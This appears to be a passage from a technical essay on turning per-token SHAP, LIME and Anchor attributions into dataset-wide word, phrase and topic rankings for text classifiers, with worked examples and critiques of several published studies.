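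Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling but loses their direction. "Good" and "nothing" then both appear as important words, and the chart doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. The order of operations also matters. For "but", `abs.mean(0)` takes absolute values before averaging and gives 0.865. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives 0.294, because positive and negative scores partly cancel in the average. The second figure can never be larger than the first, and the two are equal only when no two scores have opposite signs.

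Without `abs`, `max(0)` returns a word's highest signed score, which is +0.76 for "but", and leaves out the much stronger −1.739.

The sentiment example starts with the default chart of mean absolute values, then plots signed means in two orders. The first is the bar chart's default order, by absolute size, so strongly positive and strongly negative words can appear next to each other. The second sorts the same means by signed value. Sorting happens after averaging, so neither order reveals a word whose positive and negative scores have cancelled out.

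Publishing the signed sum S together with the sum of absolute values A solves most of the problem, because a reader can then work out the positive and negative totals:

$$\text{positive total}=\frac{A+S}{2},\qquad \text{negative total}=\frac{S-A}{2}$$

For "but" in the two real reviews, A is 2.595 and S is −0.883, so the positive attributions total +0.856 and the negative ones −1.739. For the invented "but", the totals are +9.6 and −9.6, and for "a" they are +5 and −5. Plotting each word's two totals as separate bars would show that both words have positive and negative attributions. Adding the number of occurrences would also show that "a" has a much weaker effect each time it occurs.

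### Looking at one word's scores

The individual scores remain available after a chart averages them. In SHAP's example, `shap_values[:, "but"]` selects the scores for "but" across all the reviews and passes them to the bar chart. For the two reviews in the sentiment example, those scores would be +0.76, −1.739 and +0.096, and their mean of −0.294 isn't close to any of them.

The bars are labelled with the original text of the token, but not with the sentence around it, so the user still has to go back to the reviews. Doing so is informative for "but":

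| What comes before | What comes after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| jokes that "fall flat" | "still, this film is very lovable" | +2.49 |
| "I really did," | "it is to good TV sci-fi" | +0.76 |
| "clever" | "hardly profound" | +0.096 |
| "competently handled" | "there is nothing" | −1.739 |

The top row is the capitalized "But" from the *text plot* example. That example uses the same classifier, and its values are also in log-odds, but it uses a faster setting of the explainer.

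The scores suggest that "but" mostly pushes the output towards the sentiment of the words after it. It raises the output before "lovable" and lowers it before "nothing". The science-fiction review also fits, because the classifier treats the words after "but" as praise, giving "it is to good" a score of +1.448. "Clever but hardly profound" fits less well, since its score is slightly above zero. Four occurrences are too few to establish the pattern, but it is easy to test with pairs of sentences in which praise and criticism swap places around "but".

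If the pattern holds, the signed mean of "but" depends largely on whether reviewers in the dataset more often turn from praise to criticism or the other way round. The same classifier could then give "but" a positive mean on one set of reviews and a negative mean on another. The mean of the absolute values would be less affected, but it wouldn't show that the sign of the attribution to "but" depends on the next clause.

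When a word occurs too often to read every occurrence, a histogram of its scores is a good start. The standard deviation also separates some words that have the same mean. In the invented scores, "a" and "but" both average 0, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.98. The few highest and lowest scores then show which reviews to read.

### Shares of unsplit phrases

All five statistics treat every score in the list the same way, whether the explainer measured it for that word or it is an equal share of a phrase's score. A strong word in a phrase the explainer didn't split gets the same share as the other words, so it enters the list with a weak score.

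Suppose one of the two occurrences of "superb" in the invented table is in an unsplit phrase of ten tokens, and it alone is responsible for the phrase's score of +1.5. The score is split equally, so each token gets +0.15. The mean for "superb" falls from 1.5 to 0.825, below the 0.96 of "but", while the nine other tokens each get three times the usual effect of "a" despite contributing nothing. The maximum for "superb" stays at 1.5 because its other occurrence still has that score. Of the five statistics, the maximum is the least sensitive to this dilution, provided the explainer isolated the word at least once.

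The same thing happens to "good" in the science-fiction review. One occurrence, near the end of the text, has its own score of +1.422. The other is in the phrase "it is to good", where each of the four words gets +0.362. The mean of +0.892 therefore averages the word's own score with a quarter of the phrase's score.

Splitting a phrase's score among its words can noticeably change the ranking. "By" occurs once in the two reviews, in the phrase "interesting by", which has a score of +1.277. Half of that score, +0.64, puts "by" above "entertainment", which the plot shows on its own with +0.615. Shares from phrases such as "it is to good" and "as Babylon 5 is" also make up about 63% of the total of 1.448 for "is".

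Even the marker at the start of each text can receive credit, although hiding it doesn't change the classifier's output. In the plot for the action-film review, the marker's score is +0.314, more than three times that of the second "but". The credit presumably comes from a neighbouring phrase that the explainer hadn't finished splitting.

This casts doubt on the documentation's claim that "a" ranks so high not only because it is common but also because it "had an impact on the model". In the four reviews shown on the page, "a" occurs about thirty times and never has a block of its own. Its scores are all shares of phrase scores, such as half of the +0.695 for "is a" and half of the −0.518 for "in a". Under the plot's rule for merging tokens, either the explainer never split these phrases or the effects of their parts were tiny compared with the effect left on the whole phrase.

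The absolute values of the shares "a" gets in those four reviews still add up to about 1.2, more than the 0.718 of "superb", which occurs once and has its own score. In the debugging notes' sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", "a" gets +1.22 from a single occurrence because the explainer there never separated it from "What".

Long reviews are affected most because the limit on model calls is the same for every text. When the explainer doesn't split a phrase, it divides the phrase's total equally among its tokens, so their absolute values add up to the absolute value of that total. If the tokens were scored separately, their absolute values would add up to at least as much, and to more if some scores were positive and others negative. The 157-token block in the *text plot* example contains "luxuries", "treasure" and "sissy", but all its tokens together add only 0.086 to the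 chart's absolute sums. Words that occur mainly in long reviews can therefore rank low because the explainer seldom scored them separately.

The straightforward fix is to raise `max_evals`. For a large dataset, a check that takes less computation is to recompute the ranking without the shares, using only occurrences that the explainer separated from their neighbours. In the two reviews, this would leave all three scores for "but", one of the two for "good" and two of the seven for "is". The mean absolute value for "good" would rise from 0.892 to 1.422, and "by" would drop out of the ranking.

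The second ranking is also biased, because the explainer prioritizes phrases with large effects. The occurrences it separates therefore come disproportionately from the parts of a review that moved the output most, and their average probably overstates the word's effect elsewhere. A word that ranks high both with and without the shares is a safer finding than one that ranks high in only one of the two lists.

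## Rankings of word pieces, words and phrases in three studies

SHAP's bar charts rank tokens, so "lovable" appears in them as two pieces. Researchers who publish rankings usually want larger units. The three studies below rank short phrases, words grouped into topics, and whole words. All three score these units by adding up the scores of their parts, which is sound only under some conditions.

### Adding up the pieces of a word

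Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". A classifier gives the review "unwatchable film" log-odds of −2, and the base value is 0. The attributions are −3 for "un", 0 for "watch", +1 for "able" and 0 for "film". The word's score could be the sum, the mean or the maximum of its pieces' scores:

| Rule | "unwatchable" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2 | 0 | −2 |
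| Mean | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Maximum | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Only summing the token attributions within each word preserves additivity. Every token belongs to exactly one word, so the word sums add up to the same total as the token attributions. Averaging divides each word's sum by its number of tokens, so a word split into three tokens keeps a third of its summed attribution. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so averaging lowers their ranking for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

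*Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum when comparing explanations with the words that people marked as important. This is reasonable for checking whether an explanation picked out a word at all, but with signed attributions it can make a critical word count as praise, as it does here.

### A word as a single player

As with GrammarSHAP's phrases, adding up the scores of a word's pieces can give a different result from treating the word as one player. Suppose "lovable" is split into "lov" and "able", and a classifier's log-odds for "truly lovable" rise by 3 only when all three tokens are visible. The last token to join gets the whole +3. Each token is last in a third of the orders, so each gets +1, and the pieces of "lovable" add up to +2. As one player, "lovable" would be last in half the orders and get +1.5.

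If the explainer always hides or shows "lovable" as a unit, there are only two players, "truly" and "lovable". Each comes last in half of the orders, so each gets +1.5.

The attributions add up to +3 in both cases, but "lovable" gets more credit when split into pieces because it then counts as two of the three players. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) describes the same effect in votes that require unanimity, where a voter gains power by splitting into several voters.

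*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives a formula for the value of merged players. For a word whose pieces form the set W, in a text of M tokens, it is

$$\phi_W=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus W}\frac{|T|!\,(M-|W|-|T|)!}{(M-|W|+1)!}\Big(v(T\cup W)-v(T)\Big)$$

where T runs over the coalitions of the other tokens. In the example, T is either empty or contains "truly", and each case has a weight of 1/2. "Lovable" contributes 0 in the first case and +3 in the second, which gives +1.5.

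If an interaction effect involves k pieces of a word and m tokens outside it, adding up the pieces' Shapley values gives the word k/(k+m) of the effect, while treating the word as one player gives it 1/(1+m). These shares are equal if k is 1 or m is 0, so the methods differ only for interactions between two or more pieces of a word and at least one token outside it.

The score of "not" could depend partly on how the tokenizer splits the next word. If a classifier needs all three pieces of "unwatchable" to recognize the word, "not" gets a quarter of the credit for the reversal in "not unwatchable". If "terrible" is a single token, "not" gets half of the credit in "not terrible".

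In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove that adding up the Shapley values of a group's features gives the same result as treating the group as a single player if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They add that real models and data rarely meet these conditions, and they prefer to treat each group as a player.

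The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, avoids the disagreement. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), it is the only value in its family whose scores add up when players merge. In the example, each token gets +0.75, so "lovable" gets +1.5 whether its two tokens are scored separately or merged. But the three tokens' scores add up to +2.25 instead of +3, which breaks the identity that SHAP's displays rely on.

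SHAP's default method for text also mostly avoids the problem. The Partition explainer gives each group in its tree the credit that group would get as a single unit (SHAP), and the default tree tends to join the pieces of a word before joining the word to its neighbours. The values for the pieces of "lovable" therefore add up to +1.5 after a complete run.

If a run is incomplete, the explainer divides the score of each unsplit phrase equally among its tokens, not its words, which causes a different distortion. In the 82-token block of the *Bromwell High* review, a word in three pieces would get about +0.048 and a word in one piece about +0.016, although the explainer tested neither word on its own. Adding up pieces therefore gives more weight to words that the tokenizer splits, if they often fall inside unsplit phrases.

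Researchers can also make each word a player before computing any scores, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) does. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran KernelSHAP on 100 texts with words as players and again with word pieces, using a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. One test removed the top-ranked parts of each text, and another kept only those parts. The average effects on the model's probability differed by less than 0.03 between words and word pieces, so KernelSHAP found the influential parts of a text about equally well with either unit. The tests don't show whether adding up the pieces' scores would rank the words in the same order, because they removed or kept pieces in one case and words in the other.

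### Phrases chosen by a convolutional network

In *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) rank n-grams, which here are runs of one, two or three words. Their method, CNN SHAP, works only for convolutional neural networks, an older type of text classifier. They trained one on 50,000 Amazon reviews of electronics to tell positive from negative.

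The network has 150 filters, 50 for each length of n-gram. Each filter computes a number for every n-gram of its length in the review and passes on only the highest number. In "Always do what you are afraid to do", for example, a two-word filter might compute its highest number for "are afraid". The final layer combines the 150 numbers into the probability that the review is positive.

The filters are the players. KernelSHAP computes a score for each filter, and the score goes to the n-gram that the filter picked. Every review has the same 150 players, whatever its length, though the n-grams they pick can differ. Filter 45 picked "horrible" in one review and "worse" in another.

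Different filters often pick the same or overlapping n-grams, so Zhao and colleagues first add up the scores of identical n-grams, then merge overlapping n-grams and add up their scores. If "called the customer" has a score of 0.5 and "customer service" a score of 1.2, "called the customer service" gets 1.7. Zhao and colleagues chose sums because they preserve additivity, and they report that sums also worked better than maximums in their experiments.

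Adding up the scores is justified in this network. The n-gram "no problems" has a score of +1.192, and a Shapley value for a probability cannot exceed 1, so the scores are probably in log-odds. On that scale, the final layer adds up the filters' numbers with fixed weights. The filters therefore don't interact, and their scores add up to the score they would have received if treated as one player.

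A filter's score may not belong to the n-gram it picked, because the score depends on whether the filter's output is higher or lower than it usually is in other reviews. If a filter responds to complaints and finds only a weak match, its low output counts in favour of a positive prediction, and the n-gram that matched best gets the credit. This may be why "complained" gets +0.289 and "a bedroom" +0.296 in one mixed review. The method may still credit a phrase for the absence of a complaint, although Zhao and colleagues argue that it avoids giving high scores to words that are not in the text.

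The merging step changes the ranking within a review considerably. In a review that begins "i am extremely pleased with this tv", the highest score from a single filter is +0.666, for "am extremely pleased". Four filters selected "extremely pleased", which scores +1.482 after the first step. After the second step, "am extremely pleased with" scores +3.749. "Are fantastic", from the same review, scores +0.375 both before and after merging. The top phrase's score therefore rises from about four times that of "are fantastic" after the first step to ten times after the second, mainly because several filters selected slightly different parts of the same phrase.

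Merging can also produce units that no reader would choose. In the same review, the phrase "beautiful colors easy set up", which combines praise for the picture with praise for the installation, gets +1.637.

For the whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues reject the sum of absolute values because one very high score can put an n-gram near the top even if it never appears again. They use ranks instead. After the first step, they rank the n-grams in each review by score and keep the top k. If an n-gram w is among the top k in m reviews, with ranks r₁ to r_m, its dataset-wide score is

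$$G(w)=\frac{s(r_1)+s(r_2)+\dots+s(r_m)}{m+k}$$

They suggest two versions of s. The Inverse Rank Average uses s(r) = 1/r, and the Uniform Rank Average uses s(r) = (k+1−r)/k. With k = 5 and ranks of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the first gives 0.4 and the second 0.46.

Adding k to the denominator penalizes rare n-grams. With k = 5, an n-gram that ranks first in its only review scores 1/6, or about 0.17, while one that ranks first in 45 reviews scores 0.9. This is a gentler correction than requiring a minimum number of occurrences, because it doesn't exclude any n-gram.

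These are the highest scores on the Amazon reviews under the Uniform Rank Average:

| Negative reviews | Score | Positive reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 0.757 | easy | 0.836 |
| waste | 0.754 | very pleased with | 0.740 |
| terrible | 0.733 | no problems | 0.727 |
| not worth | 0.710 | very happy with | 0.667 |
| the problem | 0.689 | i highly recommend | 0.663 |

"Easy" must have been among the top k in more than 5k reviews, since even an n-gram that always ranked first would need that many to reach 0.836.

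"No problems" is on the positive list and "the problem" is on the negative one. Zhao and colleagues use this pair to argue that phrases are more informative than single words. It is a good example because a ranking of words would divide the credit for "no problems" between "problems" and "no", which probably counts against a product elsewhere.

Counting phrases has the drawback of splitting an idea's importance among similar wordings. "Very pleased with" and "very happy with" have separate entries, and "extremely pleased" would have another, because the dataset-wide ranking uses the scores from before the merging step. The idea behind "easy" is not split this way if reviewers nearly always use that word for it. A high position can therefore reflect how uniformly people express an idea as well as how much the classifier relies on it.

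Ranking also discards the size of the scores. An n-gram that ranks first by a small margin in a bland review counts as much as one that ranks first by a large margin in an enthusiastic review. Because the positive list comes only from positive reviews, it cannot show which phrases of praise mislead the network when it classifies negative reviews.

### Words grouped into topics

In *TopEx*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare two language models trained on the same task. A list of tens of thousands of words is too long for this comparison, so they grouped the words into topics.

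Their method starts with the Partition explainer's token scores and adds up the pieces of each word. It then combines all occurrences of a word into one importance score. With O as the set of occurrences of a word w, the two steps are:

$$\phi_o=\sum_{t\in o}\phi_t \qquad\qquad g_w=C(w)\sum_{o\in O_w}\lvert\phi_o\rvert$$

In the earlier example, these steps give "unwatchable" a value of 2. Taking the absolute values before adding the pieces would give it 4.

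The weight C(w) controls how much a word's frequency affects its importance. With C(w) = 1, the importance is the sum of the absolute values of the word's scores, which favors common words. With C(w) = 1/n, where n is the number of times the word occurs, the importance is the mean of those values. In Havaldar and colleagues' example, "tasty" occurs twice, with scores of 0.73 and 1.29, so its importance is 2.02 with C(w) = 1 and 1.01 with C(w) = 1/n. They used C(w) = 1/n in their experiments.

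The importance of a topic t is then

$$G_t=\sum_{w\in t}P(t\mid w)\,g_w$$

where P(t|w) is the degree to which the word belongs to the topic. For two of their datasets, an algorithm found 30 topics from the words that tend to occur together. For the third, they used LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as positive emotion.

Dividing by a word's frequency removes the effect of repetition, but adding up the words in a topic makes the topic's score depend on how many distinct words it contains. Suppose one topic contains ten rare words with a mean absolute value of 0.2 each, and another contains a single common word with a mean of 1.5. If each word belongs fully to its topic, the first topic scores 2 and the second 1.5, even if the common word occurs in every review and the rare ones occur once each. Without the division (C(w) = 1), the second topic would score far higher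 than the first.

Havaldar and colleagues compared DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, with GPT-2. They trained both on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, short texts labeled with emotions (GoEmotions), and blog posts labeled with the author's age and gender. The models performed similarly. For example, DistilRoBERTa was 78.1% accurate at recognizing five-star Yelp reviews, and GPT-2 was 76.2% accurate. To compare the explanations, the researchers rescaled each model's topic scores to add up to 1 and subtracted one set from the other.

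Atmosphere, reviewing and entertainment were the top three topics for both models on five-star reviews. The models differed most on dining, which scored 0.012 higher for DistilRoBERTa, and negativity, which scored 0.012 higher for GPT-2. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may identify bad reviews by their negative words, while DistilRoBERTa has learned to recognize descriptions of good meals.

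The two models differed more on the emotion data. For fear, words in LIWC's negative-emotion category accounted for 0.161 of the total importance in DistilRoBERTa and 0.071 in GPT-2. For joy, positive-emotion words accounted for 0.161 and 0.107. GPT-2 therefore spread more of its importance over other categories, although its accuracy was slightly higher for joy and the same for fear.

The explanation for the Yelp results is plausible, but the scores don't fully support it. Because the scores are absolute values, they show that words in the negativity topic moved GPT-2's output more, but not whether they lowered it. The difference is also only about one percentage point of the total. The hundred most common words in each dataset were left out when the algorithm formed its topics, so words such as "not" and "but" probably don't count towards any topic.

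SHAP's defaults could also account for some of the differences. RoBERTa's tokenizer has a mask token but GPT-2's doesn't, so SHAP's text masker uses "..." for GPT-2 instead. Unless Havaldar and colleagues changed this setting, they compared each model's output on the full text with its output on incomplete text that was masked differently for the two models.

They also describe a variant that adds up the signed scores of a topic's words within each review, then takes the absolute value of each review's total and sums these across reviews. Suppose a review contains "tasty" with +0.8 and "bland" with −0.6, both fully in the food topic. The main method with C(w) = 1 counts 1.4 for the topic, and the variant counts 0.2.

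Within one review, the variant's signed topic scores add up to the difference between the base value and the output, provided each word's topic weights add up to 1. Across the dataset, absolute values stop positive and negative topics from cancelling, so the topic scores do not generally add up to the total effect, contrary to what Havaldar and colleagues state. The variant is better for measuring how far a topic as a whole moves predictions, while the main method is better for finding topics whose words matter individually.

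### Words that news-bias detectors rely on

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) ranked whole words for two classifiers that label news sentences as biased or neutral. The first, bias-detector, comes from earlier work by Ghosh and two colleagues. The second, DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, is a RoBERTa model with extra pretraining to adapt it to this kind of text. Ghosh tested both on BABE, a set of news sentences that experts labeled.

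| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Precision (flagged sentences that were biased) | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Recall (biased sentences that were flagged) | 80.1% | 70.5% |
| Neutral sentences flagged | 37 | 12 |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 | 165 |

The last row can be derived from the others, which imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, 559 of them biased. DA-RoBERTa flags fewer neutral sentences as biased but misses more of the biased ones.

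Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, calculated as shares of the sentences chosen for explanation (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The usual definition, which divides by all neutral sentences in the test set, gives 8.4% and 2.7%. The paper's headline figure of 63% fewer false positives compares the reported rates, while the counts show a reduction of 68%. Ghosh also cites a significance test (p = 0.017) to support the difference in false positives, but the test compares all errors (148 against 177), so it supports bias-detector's higher accuracy instead.

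For each model, Ghosh explained 100 sentences correctly flagged as biased, 100 correctly passed as unbiased, and all the false positives. The sample leaves out the biased sentences that the models missed, so the rankings don't cover the more common type of error.

Ghosh added up the token scores for each word. The first attempt at joining tokens into words produced strings such as "tuesdayquoting" and "dmnboasted". One correction was to split a string after common endings such as "day" or "ing" when another word could follow, but this rule could also split "daydream". A wrong boundary gives one word's score to another without changing the sentence total, so checking additivity would not reveal the error.

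The words with the highest mean absolute SHAP values for bias-detector include "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". For DA-RoBERTa, they include "heartlessness", "flippantly", "lashed", "antisemitic" and "dubious". Ghosh concludes that both models rely on emotional and judgmental language, and that DA-RoBERTa responds more to dismissive and moral terms.

The words are plausible signs of bias, but many are rare. "Heartlessness" probably occurs only once in the sample of just over 200 sentences. Ghosh recorded how often each word occurred but mentions no minimum for entering the ranking. Under the formula used by Zhao and colleagues, with k = 5, a word from a single sentence could score at most 0.17. With TopEx's C(w) = 1, it would also be ranked against the accumulated scores of common words. The contrast between "heartlessness" and "boasted" may therefore reflect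 which sentences Ghosh sampled as much as it reflects the two models.

The study also compares correct and wrong predictions. In bias-detector, words had larger absolute scores on average in false positives (0.035) than in correctly flagged sentences. In DA-RoBERTa, they had smaller scores in false positives (0.022) than in correctly flagged sentences. DA-RoBERTa also gave its false positives a lower average probability (0.67) than bias-detector did (0.80). Ghosh takes this as evidence that DA-RoBERTa's explanations match its performance better.

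The probabilities support the view that DA-RoBERTa is less overconfident when it is wrong. The average scores are harder to interpret because the same total spread over fewer words gives a higher average per word, so shorter false-positive sentences could produce bias-detector's result. One model also has only 37 false positives, and the other has only 12.

The small numbers matter even more for the types of words. Ghosh sorted the top 100 words for each outcome into categories. For bias-detector, judgmental words dominated both correct flags and false positives. For DA-RoBERTa, they dominated the correct flags, but its false positives had many more function words, such as "the" and "of", and words about time. Ghosh infers that DA-RoBERTa makes mistakes on ambiguous sentences with few clear signs of bias.

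That may be right, but a list of 100 words from 12 sentences would contain many function words anyway. Twelve news sentences have perhaps 200 different words, so about half would make the list. A hundred sentences contain many more judgmental words to fill the same 100 places. Comparing 12 false positives with repeated random samples of 12 correct flags would show how much of the shift remains.

The word "illegal" raises bias-detector's predicted probability of bias in both correctly flagged sentences and false positives, with average attributions of 0.35 and 0.14 respectively. "Claims" is the top word in DA-RoBERTa's false positives, with an attribution of 0.21, and related forms such as "claimed" are among the important words in its correct flags. An editor could use these results to check neutral sentences containing "illegal" or "claims" more carefully.

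Several other top-ranked words in bias-detector's false positives, including "said", "tuesday" and "could", lower the probability of bias. Ghosh finds it puzzling that the model still predicts bias with high confidence, and suggests that the word scores may miss interactions or context. But Shapley values do include interactions, and the scores must add up to the difference between the output and the base value. Either many smaller positive scores outweigh the negative ones, or the base value was already high because the model tends to label a row of mask tokens as biased. Reporting the base value with the word scores would distinguish between these explanations.

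## What an average over a dataset conceals

For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana, SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers about the tools they use to explain models. All ten ranked features by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work. Some knew that this mean can understate a feature that seldom matters but has a large effect when it does. The researchers then compared the mean with three other ways of summarizing the same attributions.

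Their data are tables, not text. Each row of the Adult dataset describes a person from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether that person earns at least $50,000 a year. Each row of NHANES, a long-running health study, also describes a person, and the model predicts that person's risk of dying compared with the typical risk.

### Four summaries of the same attributions

Besides the mean absolute value, the comparison covers:

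- the range, which is a feature's highest attribution minus its lowest
- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile of its attributions minus the 5th
- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions.

Age has the highest mean in both models, but the ranks of other features vary widely with the measure used. In the income model, capital loss (money lost on investments) is eighth by mean and second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain has the third-highest mean, 0.73, but is among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week has a lower mean, 0.43, but is in the top three for 34%.

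A mean of 0.73 could come from an effect of 0.73 on everyone, or from an effect of 3.65 on one person in five and none on the rest. How often capital gain ranks in the top three suggests that it is closer to the second case. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white count ranks high by the typical range. A few unusual people may account for the red count's large range.

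Seven of the ten developers then took part in a second study. They first looked at a notebook with SHAP's usual bar chart and plots of the individual attributions, then at one that added the three other rankings. For each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would check next.

Five of the seven developers looked for features whose rank differed between the charts. One traced capital gain's high mean to outliers. Another noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably reflects missing or mistyped data. The developers also became less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. The plots in the first notebook already contained all the information, but people had still trusted the bar chart too much.

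Okeson and colleagues therefore recommend letting developers compare several rankings. They don't settle on a fixed set of statistics, and the developers worried that the comparison would take too long. The study is weak evidence that the extra charts improve people's judgement. It had only seven participants, and all of them saw the single chart first, so a second look at the same model might have raised some doubts anyway. But anyone can confirm that the rankings differ by recomputing them from the same attributions.

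### Adapting the statistics to words

Comparing several rankings makes just as much sense for text, but the statistics need some changes because most words are missing from most reviews.

In the invented scores for "a", "superb" and "but", both occurrences of "superb" score +1.5. Their range is 0, so ranking words by range would put the word with the strongest effect last. It is more sensible to count a score of 0 for each review without the word, which raises the range for "superb" to 1.5.

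The same zeros can make the typical range uninformative. If a word appears in fewer than 5% of the reviews, the 5th and 95th percentiles of its scores are both 0, so its range is 0 too. In a large dataset, nearly every word would tie for last place in a ranking by range. The typical range is useful only when calculated from a word's occurrences, and only for words with enough occurrences to make the percentiles meaningful.

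When measuring how often a word ranks in the top three, it is better to divide by the number of reviews that contain the word, because dividing by all reviews favours common words. The result still depends on review length, since a word reaches the top three more easily in a review of ten words than in one of two hundred.

Okeson and colleagues also warn that an average over everyone can hide how a model treats a particular group, such as older patients. This warning applies directly to text. A sentiment classifier might respond to "cheap" differently in reviews of kettles and films, and ranking words separately for each kind of review would show the difference.

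### Spam-filter words and the problem of noise

Even a well-chosen statistic can't distinguish a word that matters from one that received a few high scores by accident. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, address this problem in rankings for several text classifiers, including two that separate spam from genuine Amazon reviews, one for toys and games and the other for home and kitchen products.

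The explanations come from Anchor, a method by the creators of LIME that produces rules instead of Shapley values. Anchor keeps one word of a text in place, hides other words at random and fills the gaps with a language model. If the classifier's prediction stays the same in a large enough share of the altered texts, the word is an "anchor" for that prediction. The result for each occurrence of a word is therefore binary.

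Counting how often a word appears in anchors favours common words, which appear in some by chance, and dividing that count by the word's number of occurrences favours rare words. Summing and averaging SHAP scores have the same respective biases. For genuine toy reviews, the top ten words by count include "it", "the", "to" and "this", while the top ten by average include "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths".

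Mor and colleagues instead treat some of the anchors as mistakes. They imagine that the words in ordinary positions come from one distribution, p, while a true anchor comes from another distribution, q. A position marked as an anchor holds a true anchor with probability α. Otherwise the mark is a mistake, and the word comes from p like any other. A word's expected share of all anchors is then αq + (1−α)p, and solving for q gives

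$$q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

A⁺ is the number of times the word is an anchor and A⁻ is the number of times it is not, counting only texts that the classifier assigned to the given label. Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so a word's score is twice its share of the anchors minus its share of the other positions. If any score is negative, a smoothing step makes all scores positive without changing their order.

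Suppose that a dataset has 100 anchors and 1,000 other positions:

| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | Count | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 95 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| broke | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.079 |
| mouths | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The count puts "the" first and the average puts "mouths" first, but the probabilistic score puts "broke" well ahead of both. On coronavirus tweets, the same correction moved "corona" from 15th to about 750th in the list for positive tweets.

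The correction does not remove every common word. If a word makes up 5% of the anchors and also 5% of the other positions, it appears among the anchors about as often as chance would predict, but it still scores 0.05 when α is 0.5. This may be why "it" and "would" remain in the top ten for genuine toy reviews, alongside "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

A SHAP user could apply the same formula by counting an occurrence as an anchor when its attribution exceeds a threshold. The ranking would then also depend on the threshold and ignore how far each attribution exceeds it.

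### How good the spam-filter rankings are

To measure the quality of a list of k words for a label c, Mor and colleagues delete the top word from every text that the classifier assigned to that label, then the top two words, and so on. With f as the classifier's probability for the label and dⁱ as text d without the top i words, the measure is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}^k=\frac{1}{k+1}\,\operatorname*{avg}_{d}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(d)-f(d^{\,i})\big)$$

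For example, if deleting one word lowers the average probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and deleting two lowers it to 0.5, the result for k = 2 is (0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.23.

With lists of 20 words, the average did worse than the other ways of combining anchors. The first few words ranked by the probabilistic score mattered most, but the plain count did about as well overall. Mor and colleagues prefer the probabilistic lists because they contain fewer uninformative words, but acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this advantage.

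Their stronger evidence comes from adding words instead of deleting them. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ten word, appended each one to all texts with the opposite label, and measured the drop in accuracy. Then they repeated the test with a different word in the same place:

| Appended sentence | Drop with the top word | Drop with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| It is just a **small** (usual) item. | 60% | 8% |
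| This store contained **classic** (board) games. | 52% | 0% |
| I was a bit **disappointed** (unsatisfied) with this game's performance. | 32% | 2% |
| People should **support** (back) others more. | 62% | 1% |

"Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" mean nearly the same, so a classifier that relied on meaning should respond to them similarly. The large gap shows that this classifier relies on the word itself. The test is limited because the researchers wrote the sentences by hand and tried only one replacement for each. Still, it is easy to repeat for a SHAP ranking and doesn't require choosing what to put in place of a deleted word.

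Much of the paper is about speed. The published Anchor code took almost two days to run on 10,000 documents. Better code cut this to over an hour, and further shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster. The program keeps a provisional top 20 and skips any word that could not enter it even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, which alone saves 30 to 40% of the time. It also tests fewer altered texts per word and gives the language model 50 candidates for each gap instead of 500. Using 50 candidates also consistently improved the ranking. The fast and slow versions generally shared about 80% of their top words.

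SHAP uses the same model calls to score every token in a text, so skipping words would save little time. Making fewer calls per text would save more, but it could bias the average. Random errors tend to cancel out over many texts, but with fewer calls the Partition explainer leaves more phrases unsplit, which consistently weakens the scores of strong words.

### Why two tests favour different rankings

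In an earlier comparison, *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) reached nearly the opposite result. They combined LIME explanations for two classifiers, one that judged the sentiment of 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, and another that sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics.

The ranking proposed with LIME orders words by the square root of the sum of their absolute attributions, which gives the same order as the sum itself. It did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and deleting its top few words had no more effect than deleting random ones. Ranking by the average did much better and was narrowly the best method for sentiment.

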